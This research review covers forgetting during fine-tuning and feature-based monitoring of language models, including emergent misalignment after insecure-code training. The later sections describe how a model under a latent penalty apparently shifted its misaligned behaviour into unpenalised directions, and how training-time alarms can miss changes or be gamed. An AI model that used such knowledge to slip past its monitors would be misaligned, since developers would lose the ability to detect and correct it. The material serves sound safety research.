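Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer of about 34 million parameters. They pretrained it on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. They also compared its activations for coherent French sentences with those for the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. After about 100 steps, the two sets of activations became much more similar, which suggests that the model was losing information about what the French sentences meant. At that point, coherent French context also began to help it less in predicting French text.

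The gap between the two stages was much shorter here than in the artificial language. Each step used 64 sequences of 512 tokens, so the representations began to deteriorate after about 3.3 million tokens. Many fine-tuning runs are longer, but the result depends on the learning rate and on how completely the training data exclude the old material.

The relearning test shows why the second stage matters. Luo and colleagues trained several checkpoints of the English-only model on both languages again. The step-100 checkpoint recovered its French almost immediately. Checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards took almost as long to relearn French as a model that had never seen it took to learn it.

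Luo and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned on French instead of English, and when they replaced French with Turkish, but they fine-tuned only once per language. They also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use a single style of code formatting, and saw a similar separation only in some cases. All of these experiments narrowed what the model should produce. When they instead gave the artificial language new rules that conflicted with old ones, the model went through a cycle of forgetting and relearning that they have not yet analysed in detail.

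### Does fine-tuning only cover up old abilities?

Jain, Kirk and colleagues had earlier argued in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024) that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and instead typically adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper. In one experiment, they built a transformer that counts how often one letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. The two counts always differed by the same number in the fine-tuning data, so the model could keep its old counting procedure and add a constant to the result.

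They tested whether an ability had survived in three ways. First, they removed a few weights or neurons, which often made the model perform its original task again and lose the new one. Second, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations, and it could still recover the original answers. Third, they trained the model on some of its original data, a method called reverse fine-tuning, and the old ability returned after a few gradient steps. They found similar results in models trained on artificial grammars and on simple children's stories.

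Of these tests, removing the wrapper gives the most direct evidence, because it restores the behaviour without teaching the model anything. The probe gives weaker evidence, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. Relearning is convincing evidence only if it is faster than learning from scratch. Luo and colleagues found that, in the artificial language, models between the two stages relearned rules at the three higher levels faster than an untrained model learned them. The models relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly, because those rules are easy to learn from scratch and the models first had to undo the suppression.

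The two papers are compatible if Jain and colleagues mostly studied models in the first stage. They deliberately used learning rates that were typically 10 to 1,000 times lower than those of pretraining, whereas Luo and colleagues kept the pretraining rate for their artificial-language models. If the scaling holds, a tenfold lower learning rate delays suppression by a factor of 10 and the loss of representations by a factor of 100. An ability could then look permanently intact only because training ended before the model lost it.

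### Forgetting in the output layer

Damage can also occur after the layers that researchers usually monitor. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a table of output embeddings, one vector per token in its vocabulary, to score every next token. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, tested how much of a model's forgetting comes from changes to this table. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean text. They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen, and measured how much freezing them reduced the increase in loss on English text and code.

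In five of the six models, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients prevented 31–51% of the forgetting without impairing the learning of Korean. These weights belong mostly to tokens that were rare in the Korean data. Freezing weights with similarly small gradients in the body of the model, between the input and output embeddings, prevented less than 3%. The body has far fewer such weights, so Han and colleagues also froze as many weights there as in the output, which prevented 0.4–12%. The sixth model collapsed at its normal learning rate and showed the same pattern only at a lower one.

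The cause is an interaction between the loss and the optimiser. Training slightly lowers a token's score whenever that token is not the correct answer, so a token that never appears in the new text only ever has its score lowered. The gradient is tiny, but it keeps pointing in a similar direction, and Adam scales it up to a full-sized step. Limiting this scaling for the output embeddings alone removed 39–68% of the forgetting in seven models of up to 12 billion parameters. Subtracting the shared part of the drift after training recovered at most 4.6%, because other changes to the output embeddings had come to compensate for it.

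An SAE on a middle layer cannot detect these changes if the model uses separate input and output embeddings. The output embeddings act after that layer, so changing them does not affect its activations. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the English features in the middle layers survived.

Where forgetting happens depends on the data. With Alpaca, a set of English instructions, freezing the whole output table prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in two Pythia models, while freezing the feedforward layers prevented 28% in one and 40% in the other. Monitoring the middle layers is therefore more likely to reveal the damage when fine-tuning uses familiar vocabulary than when it introduces a new language.

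Han and colleagues could also rank the risk from different datasets before training, using only token counts. For each dataset, they calculated the share of correct next tokens in the old test material that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. The loss on old material rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively, and the increase for Korean nearly doubles the model's perplexity. The ranking was also correct for two other models. With only three datasets, a random ranking would be correct one time in six, but the method takes little compute and provides a baseline for feature-based forecasts to beat.

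### Predicting damage before training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used latents to predict which subjects a planned fine-tuning run would affect most. Their SAE-based Transferability Score relies on a similarity between fine-tuning a model on examples and placing those examples in its prompt:

1. Give the base model questions from the fine-tuning data, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Select the 100 latents whose values change most.
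2. Do the same with questions from another subject, such as law, using worked examples from that subject.
3. Add up the squared changes in the 100 selected latents and average over the questions.

As a formula, with D for the selected latents and x for a question from the other subject:

STS = average over x of Σⱼ∈D (zⱼ with examples − zⱼ without examples)²

A high score means the subject relies on latents that the fine-tuning is likely to change. Zhang and colleagues tested the score on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which they fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems. Across subjects in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the correlation between the score and the actual size of the change in accuracy was above 0.75. The correlation was 0.77 for Qwen models fine-tuned on code and 0.71 for those fine-tuned on conversations about health. When a probe was trained to predict the changes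 from the model's activations, its predictions showed no meaningful correlation with them.

The first step worked fairly well. Of the 100 latents it selected for Qwen, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most during the actual fine-tuning on mathematics. Two random sets of 100 latents from that dictionary would typically share none.

The correlations are less reliable than they look, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them only for the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle of a range tends to raise a correlation. They also used very few subjects. With four, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and with eight it must exceed 0.71.

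Even without the score, one might have guessed that training on mathematics would lower accuracy most in subjects that use a lot of it. That guess fits Qwen and Llama, where accuracy fell most in engineering, chemistry and physics. It fits Gemma less well, because accuracy in physics and chemistry hardly changed. Comparing the score with such guesses across all 14 subjects would show how much the latents improve the predictions.

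The score predicts how much accuracy will change but not whether it will rise or fall. This limitation mattered little here because accuracy fell in nearly every subject. The score also failed for reinforcement learning, where the examples in the prompt were a poor guide to which latents would change. The correlation became strong only when Zhang and colleagues used the latents that had changed, which they could identify only after training.

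This evidence is correlational, although the paper includes two interventions. In the first, accuracy on mathematics fell quickly when Zhang and colleagues set the most changed latents to zero, but not when they removed random latents. This shows that the latents matter for mathematics, but not that changing them caused the losses in other subjects. In the second intervention, they added 220 examples from engineering and law to the training data. Engineering, which had the higher score, benefited more than law did. The researchers had picked these subjects because engineering had lost the most accuracy and law the least, so an ordinary accuracy test would have led to the same choice.

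### Finding side effects after training

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (*Reviving Your MNEME*, 2025) looked for side effects in models that had already been changed, without using the fine-tuning data or testing each ability. They trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the original and changed models with about 200 million tokens of general text. They identified the latents that had become stronger or weaker, had a language model describe them, and matched the descriptions to school subjects or harmful behaviours. If many weakened latents related to chemistry, for instance, they predicted that the changed model would be worse at chemistry.

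The table compares the share of affected subjects or behaviours found by the method, by random selection, and by GPT-4o's guesses about which areas the training would affect.

| Change to the model | Crosscoder | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge useful for weapons, three models | 88–96% | 41–47% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code, harmful behaviours | 68% | 28% | 50% |
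| Ten examples that encourage total obedience | 82% | 37% | 49% |
| Ordinary instruction data (Alpaca) | 93% | 94% | 50% |

The first row uses values from the paper's chart, which shows 88% for one model, while the paper's text gives 98%. In the last row, which is the most relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, the crosscoder did no better than chance.

Kassem and colleagues call this measure accuracy, but for the weapons experiment they define it as the share of degraded subjects that the method flagged. A method that flagged every subject would score 100%, so the measure doesn't account for false alarms. A language model given about 100,000 latents is also likely to find some that match almost any subject or harmful behaviour. Applying the method to a model with no side effects would show how often it reports damage that isn't there.

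Kassem and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The method needs a finished model, so it can help choose what to test before release but can't predict the effects of a run before the run starts.

### Preventing particular features from changing

Interventions during training can provide stronger evidence that a feature change causes a change in ability. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* studied supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, which improved reasoning but severely reduced general performance. A crosscoder comparison showed that fine-tuning suppressed features found only in the base model and adapted for reasoning the features that the base and fine-tuned models share. The paper then used gradient blocking to stop training from changing selected features.

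The gain in reasoning disappeared when the shared features were blocked but remained when the base-only features were blocked. Both conditions restrict what training can change, so each is a control for the other. The paper concludes that the model can learn to reason without suppressing the base-only features. To show that this suppression causes the loss of general performance, researchers would also have to find that blocking it prevents the loss. In a separate test, strengthening selected latents raised the base model's performance by 3.46%, which supports the claim that the base model already had some of the relevant features.

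Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a related intervention against emergent misalignment. They first looked for latents that could produce misaligned answers when strengthened in the base model and reduce them when suppressed in a misaligned model. They selected 20 such latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the base model on bad advice again, with a penalty whenever one of these latents moved further in the harmful direction than in the base model. For a latent that promotes misalignment, the penalty at each token is

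max(0, z_new − z_base)²

After ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21%. A very strong penalty lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Across six subjects, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, while the share of incoherent answers rose by less than 3 percentage points. The model still learned to give bad advice in the target subject.

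The benefit depended on which latents were penalised. Penalising random latents, or those that had changed most, gave little or only part of it. A large change is therefore not enough to show that a latent matters. This is consistent with the comparison by Chen and colleagues, in which fine-tuning reorganised activations without clear evidence of a new mechanism.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, although the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the base model removed the misalignment, so the relevant signal was already present at that layer. They also searched again and found other latents in the same layer that could influence the behaviour. The model had apparently learned to produce misaligned answers through directions that the penalty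 did not cover.

### What could an alarm during training catch?

A feature-based alarm would be most useful if it went off before harmful behaviour appeared, or if it needed much less computation than testing the behaviour. The trait-direction monitor by Nghiem and colleagues is the closest existing example, and its main advantage is that it needs less computation. It usually detected misalignment at the same checkpoint as the behavioural tests, but it only has to process 115 prompts, without generating and grading answers. It also did much better than training loss, which missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. The monitor's five false alarms all came from runs that later became dangerous, so they would have been useful warnings.

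Frequent behavioural tests can also detect misalignment early enough to stop training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 steps and tested them every five. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven combinations of model and random seed that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. To be useful, an alarm based on feature changes would have to need fewer resources than these tests or work in situations they do not cover.

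An alarm based on changes in an ability's features would often detect the loss of that ability late. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the behaviour disappeared before the features changed. The alarm could still show when the ability was becoming harder to restore, as it did for French between steps 100 and 1,000, but even this warning may come after the difficulty has started to increase. In the artificial language, continued training made the deleted rules less and less probable, so relearning times began to rise while the linear probe was still almost perfectly accurate.

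An alarm may miss a change outside the layer or directions it monitors, such as one in the output embeddings. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results show how this could happen within a single layer. Their penalty created an incentive for the model to avoid the selected latents. Ordinary monitoring creates no such incentive, but training a model not to trigger the alarm would.

A monitor can also fail on a model it wasn't calibrated for. When Nghiem and colleagues applied theirs to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibrating it, the version that had worked best on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibration on that model's own fine-tuning runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. This requires runs in which misalignment has already occurred, so the method best suits developers who repeatedly fine-tune similar models.

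Changes that do little harm to the model can trigger false alarms. In Gupte and colleagues' study of self-generated text, an alarm based on reconstruction error would have gone off for Gemma's late layer, even though there was no clear evidence that concepts there had become harder to read.

The behaviour used to calibrate an alarm can be misleading too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained the misalignment in its experiments. It also found that neither the cosine similarity of LoRA weights nor the size of the gradients reliably changed when the behaviour did. Both measure weights or updates rather than features, so the result does not rule out a feature-based alarm. But if harmful training answers are systematically shorter or longer than harmless ones, an alarm could learn to detect length. Training one set of models on harmful answers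 and another on harmless answers of the same length would test for this.
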